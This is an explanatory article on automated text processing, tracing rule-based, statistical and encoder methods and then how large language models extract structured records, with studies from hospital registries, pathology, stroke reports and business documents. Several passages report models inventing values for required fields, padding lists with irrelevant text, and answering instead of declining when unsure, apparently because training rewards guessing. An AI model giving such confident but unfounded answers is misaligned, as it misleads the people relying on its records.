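# Text tasks that large language models made workable, and how to tell them from hype-driven deployment

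## What made text-processing tasks hard before large language models?

Text processing is the use of computers to extract usable information from written language, such as letters, contracts, medical notes, news reports and emails. Most organisations hold far more of this material than their staff can read. A database handles dates or prices easily, but free text has no columns, and people can state the same fact in hundreds of ways. Researchers have worked on the problem since the early 1960s, and their methods did well within narrow limits. In the 2020s, large language models, which are trained on enormous quantities of text and can follow instructions written in ordinary prose, took over much of the work.

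Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 complaint letters. Extraction turns the free text of each letter into named fields, such as date, ward, drug and dose. Classification assigns each letter to one or more categories from a list, such as waiting times, staff attitude or medication errors. Search, or retrieval, finds the letters that meet a particular need, such as every letter about a patient who fell. A careful clerk could do all of this by hand, given time. When a machine does it, the issue is how good the results are and how much they cost.

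### Scoring the output

To evaluate a program, somebody first has to decide what the right answers are. Suppose experts read all 10,000 letters and find 200 about falls. Their list is the reference standard. A search program then returns 100 letters, of which 80 are on the list. Its precision, the share of returned items that are right, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its recall, the share of right items that it returned, is 80 out of 200, or 40%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.53. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a program needs both high precision and high recall to get a good F1. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the program handled 9,860 of the 10,000 letters correctly, or 98.6%, but a program that returned nothing would have scored 98%.

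The experts may also disagree with each other. *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, Sebastiani's survey from the early 2000s, gives the example of a news story about Bill Clinton attending the funeral of the jazz trumpeter Dizzy Gillespie. An editor could file it under politics, jazz, both or neither. Researchers therefore have two people label the same documents and measure how often they match. Suppose two readers each mark 200 letters in a box of 10,000 as being about falls, but only 120 letters are on both lists. They agree on 98.4% of the box, but two people marking 200 letters each at random would agree on about 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that is (0.984 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

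Published studies of real complaints show how much correcting for chance matters. In *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on patient complaints*, a study of an Irish teaching hospital, coders agreed on 86% of a sample before any correction for chance. In *Getting the whole story*, two researchers coded 108 reports from patients, and their chance-corrected agreement (Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa) was 0.69 on the broad area of the problem but only 0.55 on its specific category. When trained people differ that much, a machine that disagrees with one reader's labels about as often as a second reader would may not be making mistakes.

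### The older methods and what each one needed

The simplest way to sort letters is to write rules about words. In the 1980s a firm called Carnegie Group built such a system, Construe, for the Reuters news agency. A sample rule, which Sebastiani reproduces, files a story under "wheat" if it contains "wheat" and "farm", or "bushels" and "export", or "wheat" and "winter" without "soft", and so on. Construe's builders reported a score of 0.90 at the point where precision equals recall, better than the best trained classifiers of the late 1990s. Sebastiani is wary of that number, because nobody ran another classifier on the same articles and they may have been a favourable selection. The larger problem was the work of writing and maintaining the rules. Each category needed a subject expert and an engineer to turn the expert's knowledge into rules, and both had to come back whenever the categories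 changed. For the hospital, a rule for falls has to catch "slipped" and "found on the floor" but ignore "fell ill" and "fell asleep", and medication errors need a separate set of rules.

Extraction rules take even more work to write, since they must locate a fact as well as detect a subject. Riloff (1993), in *Automatically Constructing a Dictionary for Information Extraction Tasks*, describes a system that used a dictionary of 389 patterns to fill in a fixed template (perpetrator, victim, weapon and so on) from news reports of terrorist attacks in Latin America. One pattern matched "kidnapped" in the passive and took the subject of the clause as the victim, and a separate one handled the active form. Two graduate students with long experience of the system needed roughly 1,500 hours to write the dictionary, and it was useless for any other subject. However, *Development of the user-friendly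 decision aid Rule-based Evaluation and Support Tool (REST)* (2025) cites specific cases in which rules still equal or beat both machine learning and language models, and notes that they do well where the vocabulary is restricted and uniform.

From the early 1990s, researchers increasingly had people label a set of documents, then used a training procedure to find which words go with which label. The program usually reduces each document to word counts weighted by tf-idf, which multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the document by the logarithm of the ratio of total documents to documents containing the word. If "dizzy" occurs three times in one letter and appears in 100 of 10,000 letters, its weight in that letter is 3 × log(100), or 6 in base ten. A word that appears in every letter gets a weight of zero. Word order is lost, so "the nurse ignored the doctor" and "the doctor ignored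 the nurse" have identical word counts.

This crude representation of a document works surprisingly well. *An Intelligent System for Classifying Patient Complaints Using Machine Learning* found that single-word weights were enough to sort hospital complaints, and that multi-word phrases brought no significant gain. But the method needs labelled examples, often thousands of them. *Triaging Patient Complaints* (Elmessiry, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) used more than 14,000 complaints to compare six classifiers on one task, deciding whether a complaint concerned a physician or the physician's practice. Sebastiani argues that labelling examples is easier than writing rules, because people can recognise an instance of a category more easily than they can define the category. That seems right, but a new category still needs new labels.

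The documents can change too. *Extracting actionable information from microtexts* (2020) reports a test of a trained classifier and a set of hand-written rules on a second collection of short messages. People had written "donate blood" and "blood donation" in the first collection, and "blood donors" and "blood requirements" in the second. The classifier's precision fell on every topic. The rules lost precision on two topics and gained on two others, though the classifier still had higher recall.

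Topic models don't need labelled data. The usual one, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities, and a program searches for the combination that best fits the words in the collection. The output is lists of words. Karami et al. (2018), in *Computational Analysis of Insurance Complaints*, ran one on complaints about the American insurer GEICO and settled on 30 topics. One list included "rental", "claim", "pay", "days" and "deductible", which the researchers named "Rental Car and Deductible" after discussing it until they agreed. *Predictive Analysis of CFPB Consumer Complaints Using Machine Learning* (2024) applied the method to a much larger set of 1.7 million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and got headings such as credit reporting and mortgages, which the bureau would almost certainly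 have expected.

Users can't ask a topic model a question. If the hospital wants to know about falls and no topic about falls emerges, it can only change the settings and run the program again. Analysts still use the method and work around this weakness by training more models. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) uses one model for each type of issue and one for each company, so every complaint gets two separate topic readings.

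The last of the older methods is the fine-tuned encoder. A developer takes a small language model already trained on general text (the best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018) and trains it further on labelled examples of one task. Unlike a word count, an encoder represents each word in its context, so it treats "fell" differently in "fell asleep" and "fell in the bathroom". Encoders are still competitive for sorting documents, but they need labelled examples. For *CUAD* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had dozens of legal experts mark the passages in contracts that a lawyer ought to review, which produced over 13,000 annotations. The researchers described the performance of models of this family as "nascent" and found that it depended strongly on the number of training examples.

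### Unaffordable, and impossible

Most of the tasks that people called intractable took too much work to set up. If a reader needs three minutes per letter, the whole box of 10,000 letters takes 500 hours. If building an extraction system takes 1,500 hours, as the terrorism dictionary did, it only saves time after 1,500 / 0.05 = 30,000 letters, even if running it takes no work. Reuters could justify that because news arrived every day, but a hospital with one box could not. If the question was only a manager's hunch, 500 hours of reading wasn't worthwhile either, so nobody asked it. *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* (Koh, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes the result in health care, where staff often resolve complaints one at a time and don't examine the patterns across them. The study's own reference standard took two trained coders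 for each of 1,816 complaints, and a third wherever the two disagreed.

Better tools often saved work in one place but required labor or expertise elsewhere. Riloff's program, AutoSlog, proposed dictionary entries automatically, and a person needed only five hours to weed out the bad ones, such as an entry that would have recorded a kidnapping wherever the word "took" appeared with an object. The resulting dictionary performed 98% as well as the hand-built one, but AutoSlog needed 1,500 texts in which people had already marked the answers. *Extreme Extraction* (2015) introduced a tool meant to cut the work to an hour for each relation, such as who killed whom, but the user had to be an expert who could write rules based on the grammatical structure of sentences.

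Labels could be very expensive where only professionals could supply them. *LegalBench-RAG* (2024) estimates that repeating the contract annotation of Hendrycks and colleagues, which covered one set of questions about one kind of document, would cost about $2 million. Its assumptions of 9,283 pages, four reviews of each, five to ten minutes per review and $500 an hour actually give a range of $1.5 million to $3.1 million.

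Some tasks were out of reach whatever the budget. For *DocRED*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2019) had people mark 56,354 facts in 5,053 Wikipedia articles, each fact a relation between two named things. A fine-tuned BERT recognised the names with an F1 of 90.5%, but the relations were harder to extract, and at least 40.7% of the facts could only be put together from several sentences. One article says in its first sentence that Stockholm is the capital of Sweden and in its fourth that a building called Riddarhuset is in Stockholm, so the reader has to conclude that Riddarhuset is in Sweden. In a sample that the researchers analysed by hand, 61.1% of the relations needed some reasoning: linking two facts through a third, working out whom "he" refers to, or applying common sense. The share is probably lower in ordinary text, since Yao and colleagues discarded articles with few names or relations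 to encourage reasoning. The methods of the day did markedly worse on this task than on single sentences, even with more than 34,000 labelled facts to train on, so a shortage of labels was not the only problem. A complaint letter is just as hard when the writer puts her mother on Ward 6 in the first paragraph, moves her to Ward 9 in the second and has her fall "the next night" in the third.

### Blair and Maron's test of legal search

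Search looked like the exception, because a computer can index every word of every document without rules or labels. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested that idea on a real lawsuit, using IBM's STAIRS system to search just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages. A confidentiality agreement kept Blair and Maron from naming the case, but Bauman (1994), in *Text retrieval*, later identified it as the litigation over San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit, where an automatic train had run through the last station and into the car park.

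The two lawyers leading the defence wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals turned the requests into queries, the lawyers judged the results, and they repeated this until the lawyer stated in writing that he was satisfied, meaning that he believed he had more than 75% of the relevant documents. The researchers measured recall only after that, and to do so they had to find relevant documents that everyone had missed. For most requests, under 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have contained almost no relevant documents. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) explains that the researchers instead altered the lawyers' own queries. If a query required four terms, they sampled documents that contained three of them but not the fourth, and did the same for the other combinations. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from.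 Relevant documents outside the sampled sets were not counted, so the recall figures are upper limits.

Over the 40 requests that they scored, precision averaged 79% and recall 20%.

The lawyers' searches missed relevant documents because the lawyers had failed to guess the words used in them. People who were angry about the accident called it an accident, while those who might be to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". A device that the lawyers knew as "trap correction" appeared elsewhere as "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". Misspellings such as "guage" hid more documents. Some single words matched over 10,000 documents, so the searchers added terms to narrow the results, but this made them miss more relevant documents. The searcher had to think of each added term, and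 the document had to contain it. If each of these two conditions is met independently with a probability of 0.7, a five-term query finds 0.7 to the tenth power, or under 3%, of the relevant documents. The lawyers didn't notice the problem because they saw only the documents their searches returned, and four in five of those were useful.

In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, Salton (1986) argued that the performance Blair and Maron measured was typical and even good. Medlars, a medical literature service whose documents human experts indexed by hand, had reached 19% recall at 80% precision on narrow searches. In a NASA test, searching the text of titles and abstracts found 78% of the relevant documents, while manual indexing found 56%. Blair and Maron had recommended manual indexing without testing it. Salton's argument is stronger than theirs, and Bauman also reports that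 text search is not inherently limited to 20% recall. Neither point explains the gap between how much the lawyers believed they had found and how much they had found.

Few buyers could have discovered such a gap themselves, because the study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. According to Blair, IBM claimed that its internal studies showed recall of 80% to 90%. The system had also helped the defence in a way that did not depend on recall. The company persuaded the other side that it had a better command of the documents, which helped bring about a settlement before Blair and Maron ran their test.

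A tool fits a defined task when it does the task better than the available alternatives, or equally well for less money. A deployment is hype-driven when the reasons for it, such as pressure, imitation or publicity, would hold even if the tool worked no better than the alternative. A baseline is the cheaper or existing method that a new tool must beat, and Salton found that the STAIRS study lacked one.

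## How can one model do a text task it was not trained for?

People used to have to write new rules or label new examples for every task, but a large language model needs only a description of the task. The hospital can type in ordinary English what it wants from its complaint letters, paste in a letter and get the fields back, although nobody trained the model for this task.

### From predicting text to following instructions

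Given some text, a language model estimates the probability of every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) compares this to logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a few weighted predictors. The model computes thousands of its own predictors from the text and combines them into a score for each token in its vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation.

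Developers train the model to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text, adjusting its weights to make the actual next token more probable. This also teaches it to process documents, because a lot of text is hard to predict without doing a task. The text includes articles with summaries, sentences with translations, and reports with tables of their main figures. To predict what follows "Amount claimed:" at the end of an insurance report, a model has to find the amount further up.

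*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed how much a model trained in this way can do from the prompt alone. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, a description of each task, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and then a new case to complete. They did not change the model's weights. They called this few-shot learning, or "one-shot" with a single example and "zero-shot" with instructions alone. Fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last score was the best until then for a model with no documents to consult. GPT-3 struggled on some reading-comprehension tests. It is long obsolete, but few-shot prompting is still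 common.

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. For ordinary letters and forms, recognition seems more likely. If so, a category the hospital invented will need more explanation than "staff attitude".

A model trained only to predict text may respond to an instruction by writing another one, as if continuing a list of exam questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and then on people's judgments of which responses are better. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes few-shot prompting as a form of pattern completion and reports that training on human feedback particularly improves zero-shot performance.

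### One letter, four fields

Suppose the hospital's box contains this letter:

> I rang on the 3rd and again last week and nobody has called back. My mother's hearing aids vanished when your staff moved her off Ward 6. They were £1,240 the pair. One has since turned up in a slipper so we are only asking for the other. Mrs D. Okafor

The hospital wants the claimant's name, the date of the loss, the amount claimed and the reason. It lists these fields in a schema, which gives each one a name, a type (text, date, number) and usually a short explanation. Schemas and completed records are usually written in JSON, which most software can read. The prompt contains an instruction, the schema and the letter, and perhaps another letter with its completed record as an example.

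The model then writes the record one token at a time, and each token depends on the whole prompt and everything written so far. The name is easy because it appears in the letter, but the amount is harder because the letter gives £1,240 and the right answer is £620.

Early users often found that the model put a friendly sentence before the data, or left out a bracket, and that their software then rejected the record. Constrained decoding prevents this. At each step a program works out which tokens the schema permits, sets the probability of all the others to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. If the amount must be a bare number, the step might look like this, with invented probabilities and each number treated as one token:

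| Next token | Probability before | Permitted? | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1240 | 0.45 | yes | 0.75 |
| £ | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| 620 | 0.15 | yes | 0.25 |
| about | 0.10 | no | 0 |

The permitted tokens' probabilities sum to 0.60, so each is divided by 0.60. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can never make the right answer less probable, so long as the schema permits that answer and the prompt, the expected format and any prior reasoning stay the same. In the table, the right answer's probability rises from 0.15 to 0.25. But the wrong number is still three times as probable, and the hospital would most likely record a claim for £1,240.

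### Valid records with wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how often models produce records that fit the schema but contain wrong values. They work for a company that makes one of the 21 models they tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, produced records that matched the schema for 99.97% of 5,000 texts, but only 48.6% of its records were correct in every field. The scoring counted "United States" as an error where the reference standard had "American", so the share of usable records was probably higher. Other errors were real, as when a meeting transcript gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35 and a model recorded 25 to 35, a mistake that no format check can catch.

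Enforcing a schema can even hide errors, because a wrong value is harder to notice than a missing field. In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) ran models on 995 short business messages, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with enforcement as well. With enforcement, the 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, by then about a year old, stopped leaving out fields. But its perfect records fell from 433 to 364, and every imperfect record now contained a wrong value.

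Researchers disagree about whether enforcing a format itself makes answers worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small 2024 model, turn meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid both with and without enforcement, but 91.5% were right when the prompt merely asked for the format, against 48.0% with enforcement. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes. Nguyen and colleagues, however, kept the prompt and format identical across a range of open models and found that enforcement consistently matched or beat free generation. *The Format Tax* (2026) also attributes most of the loss in accuracy to asking for a format and little to enforcing it.

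The evidence favours Nguyen and colleagues. If Ray's unconstrained outputs were already valid, the decoder had almost no tokens to block, so blocking could hardly have changed so many answers. Something else must have differed, perhaps the order or spacing of the fields, which a validity check ignores but a decoder may enforce.

A form can still reduce accuracy if it leaves no room for working. When Ray enforced a form with a single answer field on three very small models, their accuracy on two-step arithmetic fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. Mrs Okafor's claim also needs a step of arithmetic. The hospital could let the model reason in prose before filling in the form, or add a field for the working. That field has to come before the amount, because the model writes the fields in order and can't use working it has not yet written.

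### Longer documents, page images and tools

GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 English words, and the instructions, examples and document all had to fit. Current models accept whole reports, as well as pictures of pages. Previously, a separate program had to turn a scan into text before extraction, and its misreadings carried over into the record. The model in the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) takes an image of a page and a list of field names, and returns a record with exactly those fields, leaving a field empty where the page has no value. Such a model could have read Mrs Okafor's text even if she had written it by hand.

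Tool use extends the same mechanism. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result joins the text from which the model predicts its next token. The model can open a file, write code to pull out a table, count the rows and correct its own record. In *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a single model call on 370 business documents. They work for the company behind LlamaExtract, which came first in their test. In a single call, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages but only 27.9% on documents of more than 50 pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, using tools, reached 88.1% on the long documents. Opus 4.8 is also a larger and more expensive model, so tools probably account for only part of the difference.

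### What a new task costs

With older methods, such as Riloff's dictionary, almost all the cost was in setup. Writing a schema and a prompt for a language model may take only an afternoon, but processing each document costs money. Zhang and colleagues measured at most 1 cent per page for single calls to commercial models in mid-2026, and 16.2 to 27.8 cents for models working with tools. If the hospital's 10,000 letters average two pages, a single-call run costs at most $200, and a run with tools costs $3,240 to $5,560. Both are far cheaper than 500 hours of reading, so the manager can now test a hunch. But adding a question to the schema later means paying for another run, and beyond some volume a small trained classifier is cheaper.

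Checking the output costs more than running the model. Someone has to label a sample of letters by hand, compare the model's records with those labels, and repeat this whenever the letters or the prompt change. At three minutes a letter, a sample of 500 takes 25 hours. Fang and colleagues also count the time staff spend learning the tools and trying prompts, and conclude that manual labelling can still be cheaper for a small project. If an error would be serious enough that a clerk has to compare every record with its letter, the work still takes most of the 500 hours.

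Reviewers work faster if the record shows where each value came from. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, neither single calls nor agents returned this information by default. The best specialised service had an F1 of 84.9% for correct values with the right page, but only 46.4% for correct values with the right place on the page.

### Missing values and forced answers

Mrs Okafor never says when the hearing aids disappeared. A model free to leave the date empty might do so with probability 0.8 and divide the other 0.2 among various dates, mostly the 3rd, the day she rang. If the schema requires a date, constrained decoding forbids the empty value and scales the probabilities of the dates up to sum to 1. The hospital then gets a plausible but wrong date. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues does not help here, because the schema has ruled out the right answer. The record also looks the same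 whether the model gave a value a probability of 0.3 or 0.99.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested models on inputs that could not support an answer, such as a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made up an answer in 2% of trials when asked in prose how people had reacted, but in all 40 trials when given a form with a required field for sentiment. When the form included an "insufficient evidence" option, GPT-5.5 chose it every time, but all nine open models, none larger than 26 billion weights, still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form and replied in prose, which is honest but would break most software.

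The type of field also matters. In another of Usman's tests, a support ticket recorded a phone call that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment, such as "frustrated", from the fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because the text field let it write that no quote was available. Every fixed list should therefore include a "not stated" option, and the hospital needs to check that its model uses it.

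A small model may choose an unsuitable option even when it is allowed to answer "None". Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights a list of ten tools and the option "None", and compared free answers with answers restricted to the list. When no tool was suitable, the restriction lowered the share of correct "None" answers in four of six comparisons, by up to 29.5 percentage points. The same problem arises when a model sorts letters into categories and a letter fits none of them.

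### Lists that are too short or too long

When a model lists the items in a document, it predicts after each one whether to write another or close the list, just as it predicts the rest of its text. It keeps no separate count of how many items the document contains. If it has a 1% chance of closing the list too early after each item, it will complete a list of 20 items about 82% of the time, but a list of 300 only 5% of the time. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) makes the related point that, without a set order to work through, a model has no criterion for whether it has finished, even if its output length is unlimited.

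Zhang and colleagues found that in long documents the models mostly dropped whole records and rarely misread them. On tables of more than 1,000 rows, every model that worked in a single call scored below 10%. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* (2026), a different benchmark with the same name, found that output length predicted failure better than input length. None of the models it tested produced a valid record on a schema with 369 fields. Long inputs also cause losses. *ATOM* (2025) reports that most of five leading models from 2024 and 2025 captured a smaller share of the facts as the text grew, and its method splits text into pieces of under 400 tokens. Splitting a document reduces omissions, but somebody then has to merge the results and remove duplicates.

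Requiring a minimum number of items causes the opposite error, in which models pad the list. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested eight open models on documents that contained fewer items than the schema asked for. Without a minimum, 34.5% of the lists were too long, and stating one in the schema raised this to 55.4%. One email contained a single request, and a model that had to return at least three also listed a background remark and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". Most of the extra entries were real text from the document, so about half passed a check that each entry appears in the source. Automatic retries that sent the validation error back to Qwen3.5-9B raised its share of padded lists from 10.0% to 69.0%.

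### Wording and updates

A model predicts from text that includes the prompt, so rewording the prompt changes the probabilities of everything after it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for the 2023 model Llama-2-70B-chat. Newer models are less sensitive to wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that sensitivity falls with model size and instruction training, and that a single worked example reduces it substantially.

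This sensitivity has not gone away. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested small models on deciding whether to flag content, and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one set of texts, the swap cut the false-alarm rate of Google's Gemma-2-9B from 26% to 4% but raised its miss rate from 6% to 46%. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), sensitivity in later models has moved from the choice of examples to things like the requested format and the available tools. The hospital should try several wordings on some of its labelled letters, then test the best one on the rest, because some of the apparent gain on the first set will be luck.

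The model can also change. Fang and colleagues warn that companies may alter the models they host without notice and withdraw old versions, so the same prompt can give different records a few months later. Recording the model version and exact prompt makes such a change easier to trace, but it won't bring back a withdrawn model. An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can keep the version it tested, though Fang and colleagues note that a different computing environment can still alter some outputs. Users of a hosted model can rerun the labelled letters at regular intervals to check for changes.

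## How well do language models extract facts from documents?

American hospitals employ trained abstractors to fill in forms for national registries of heart procedures. The registries ask hundreds of questions about each patient, and the abstractors answer them by reading the hospital's notes and test results. This job is a good test for a language model because the documents are real and untidy, the questions have written definitions, and two abstractors can fill in the same form separately, which gives a measure of how well people do.

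### A cardiac registry

Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, ran such a test at two hospitals. At the first, they ran a pilot with three patients to find out which documents could answer which questions. For a question about medical history, the model identified an average of 89 possible sources per patient, but could get an answer from fewer than half of them. Abstractors used these results to list the relevant types of document for each group of questions. At the second hospital, with 25 patients, the models saw only documents of the listed types. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the harder questions, and Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, answered the easier ones. Anthropic has since replaced both.

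The second hospital's form had 232 questions, not all of which applied to every patient, and produced 4,214 answers. Two certified abstractors answered everything independently before anyone looked at the model's output, then settled their differences by discussion. They had initially agreed on about 98% of the answers. The model matched the settled answer exactly in 87% of cases and partly in 2%, gave a different answer in 9% and declined to answer in 1%. If one abstractor was right each time they disagreed, they made errors in about 1% of answers on average, roughly a tenth of the model's rate. This slightly understates their error rate, because they also wrote the reference standard and would not have noticed a mistake they both made.

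Before the test, the abstractors had sorted the questions into six categories by how much judgment each one takes. These are the results for the 157 questions with at least 20 answers:

| Category | Example | Questions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication and event flags | Did the patient go home with this drug? | 62 | 96.1% |
| Presence of a condition | Does the patient have diabetes? | 41 | 94.9% |
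| Administrative details | Date of birth | 18 | 93.7% |
| Measurements | Haemoglobin level | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | Why did the patient need the procedure? | 22 | 76.6% |
| Event timing | When did the patient arrive? | 4 | 62.0% |

The last figure comes from only 100 answers to four questions, and accuracy varied widely between questions. The model got the start of the procedure right for 88% of patients but the time of arrival for only 20%. The ambulance crew, the triage nurse and the ward may each write down a different arrival time, and the abstractor has to decide which one counts. Accuracy was lowest, at 12%, on the reason for the visit, which required weighing symptoms, heart tracings, blood tests and the doctors' narrative and then choosing from a list of codes.

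Matheson and colleagues argue that questions like these do have right answers, because otherwise the abstractors would have disagreed about as often as the model erred, and they did not. The study has no record of agreement by category, but the abstractors disagreed on only about 84 answers in total. Even if all 84 were among the roughly 640 answers to the 26 interpretation and timing questions, the abstractors would still have agreed on 87% of those answers, whereas the model's accuracy averaged 74%. This argument doesn't work for a single question, though. For example, the abstractors may well have disagreed often about arrival times, which make up only 25 answers.

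The prompt told the model to answer when confident and to decline otherwise, but it declined only 43 times. It declined 0.2% of the medication and event flags and 4.9% of the timing questions, though it got far more than 4.9% of the timing questions wrong. It gave an arrival time for all 25 patients and got five right. When Usman gave GPT-5.5 an input with no evidence, the model reliably chose "insufficient evidence". Here the records contained several candidate answers, and the model picked one. Matheson and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because if developers mark answers only as right or wrong, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average and a refusal scores zero.

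The study has two overall accuracy figures: 89.6% across all answers, and 84.0% averaged over the 232 questions, so that each question counts once however many patients it applied to. The second is lower because the model did worse on the rare questions. It averaged 91.5% on the 157 common questions, which implies about 68% on the other 75. Those 75 are a third of the form but produced only about 8% of the answers, so they barely affect the first figure. A hospital can use 89.6% to estimate how many answers will be right, but to decide whether to trust the model with a particular question, it needs the score for that question.

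Matheson and Castillo work for Carta Healthcare, which conducted the study, and the other two authors, both at Stanford, advise the company. Carta's abstractors produced the reference standard, so a result in which people beat the model is not awkward for the company.

### Pathology and stroke reports

Matheson and colleagues compared the model only with people. *Prompt, Plan, Extract* (Pathak, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with a fine-tuned encoder on 13 fields from lung cancer surgery reports at the University of Florida. The encoder, GatorTron, had already received general training on medical records. One copy found the relevant phrases in a report, and another linked each phrase to its heading. Three people labelled 286 reports to train and test the two copies, and the training took about 22 hours on one graphics processor. The language models saw no labelled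 examples. A program had them split each report into sections, plan the extraction, pull out the values and merge them into a record.

GatorTron reached an F1 of 0.960 on 53 reports it had not seen. The five language models scored between 0.831 (Google's Gemma 3 27B) and 0.893 (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b). All were open models from August 2025 or earlier, so they were already behind the best models when the study appeared in June 2026.

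The language models missed few facts, with recall of 0.924 to 0.957 against GatorTron's 0.977. Their precision was lower, at 0.748 to 0.843 against 0.944, partly because of the labels. On whether the tumour had invaded the lining of the lung, GatorTron scored 1.000 and no language model exceeded 0.35. The people labelling the reports often skipped this field when the pathologist had written "not identified", and GatorTron learned to skip it too, while the language models recorded the negative finding. Pathak and colleagues offer this as the explanation, but they had written a scoring rule to disregard such answers, so something else probably went wrong too. The gap was smaller on tumour size, where the best language model scored 0.849 and GatorTron 0.931. On cancer stage, IBM's small Granite 3.3 8B scored higher than GatorTron, 0.994 to 0.970, but there were so few reports that the difference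 amounts to only one or two of them.

A hospital that already has labelled reports and a stable form should therefore train a small model. A hospital without labels could start using a language model immediately, but it would have to accept more false entries.

*Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (Zhong, Porto and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 22 open models extracted eight facts from each of 2,416 reports of stroke operations to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. The reports came from three hospitals in one health system. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the most accurate, at 94.8%, although it was nearly two years old when the study came out in October 2026. Its accuracy was 99.1% on whether the surgeon had placed a stent in the carotid artery in the neck, and 87.3% on the stroke severity score.

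Hospital staff with years of experience but no formal clinical training produced the reference standard. To check who was right when the model and the staff disagreed, Zhong and colleagues drew 20 such cases for each fact and gave them to two senior stroke physicians and four medical students, with votes weighted by experience. The panel sided with the model in all 20 cases on whether the patient had received a clot-dissolving drug, and in 19 of 20 on the severity score. If that ratio holds for every disagreement about severity, and the staff and the model rarely made the same mistake, the model's true accuracy on the severity score was about 99%.

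The staff did better on angioplasty inside the skull, in which the surgeon widens an artery with a balloon. The panel sided with them in 19 of 20 cases. Doctors had described the procedure as "balloon remodeling" or given only the name of the device, and the model did not connect these with the category, much as Blair and Maron's lawyers never thought to search for "air truck". The scoring also favoured the winning model. The staff sometimes took facts from tables that the model never saw, so Zhong and colleagues scored a fact only where Llama 3.3 70B had given an answer. This excluded any fact in the report that Llama had missed.

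### Business documents

Hospital reports are mostly short, and the forms in the last two studies had only eight and 13 fields. Business forms can be far larger. Two benchmarks cover them, both called ExtractBench. One is from Contextual AI and the other is from LlamaIndex, which makes LlamaExtract.

Contextual AI's ExtractBench, published in February, has only 35 documents. No model succeeded on its 369-field form for American companies' annual and quarterly reports, which took a person about eight hours to fill in for one report. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since superseded, tried seven reports each. In 20 of these 42 attempts the model left a stray comma before a closing bracket, which strict software rejects, and in 19 it returned nothing usable, so the failures are weak evidence about how well the models read. On loan agreements, which averaged 137 pages but needed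 only 13 fields, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 86.9% of the fields right.

When the researchers switched on each company's version of constrained decoding, which should prevent stray commas, the number of valid records across the benchmark fell from 107 out of 210 to 77. The commercial services reject forms that are too large or complicated for them, and all of them rejected a 31-field form for CVs. Splitting a large form into several small ones is the obvious remedy, but the researchers did not test it.

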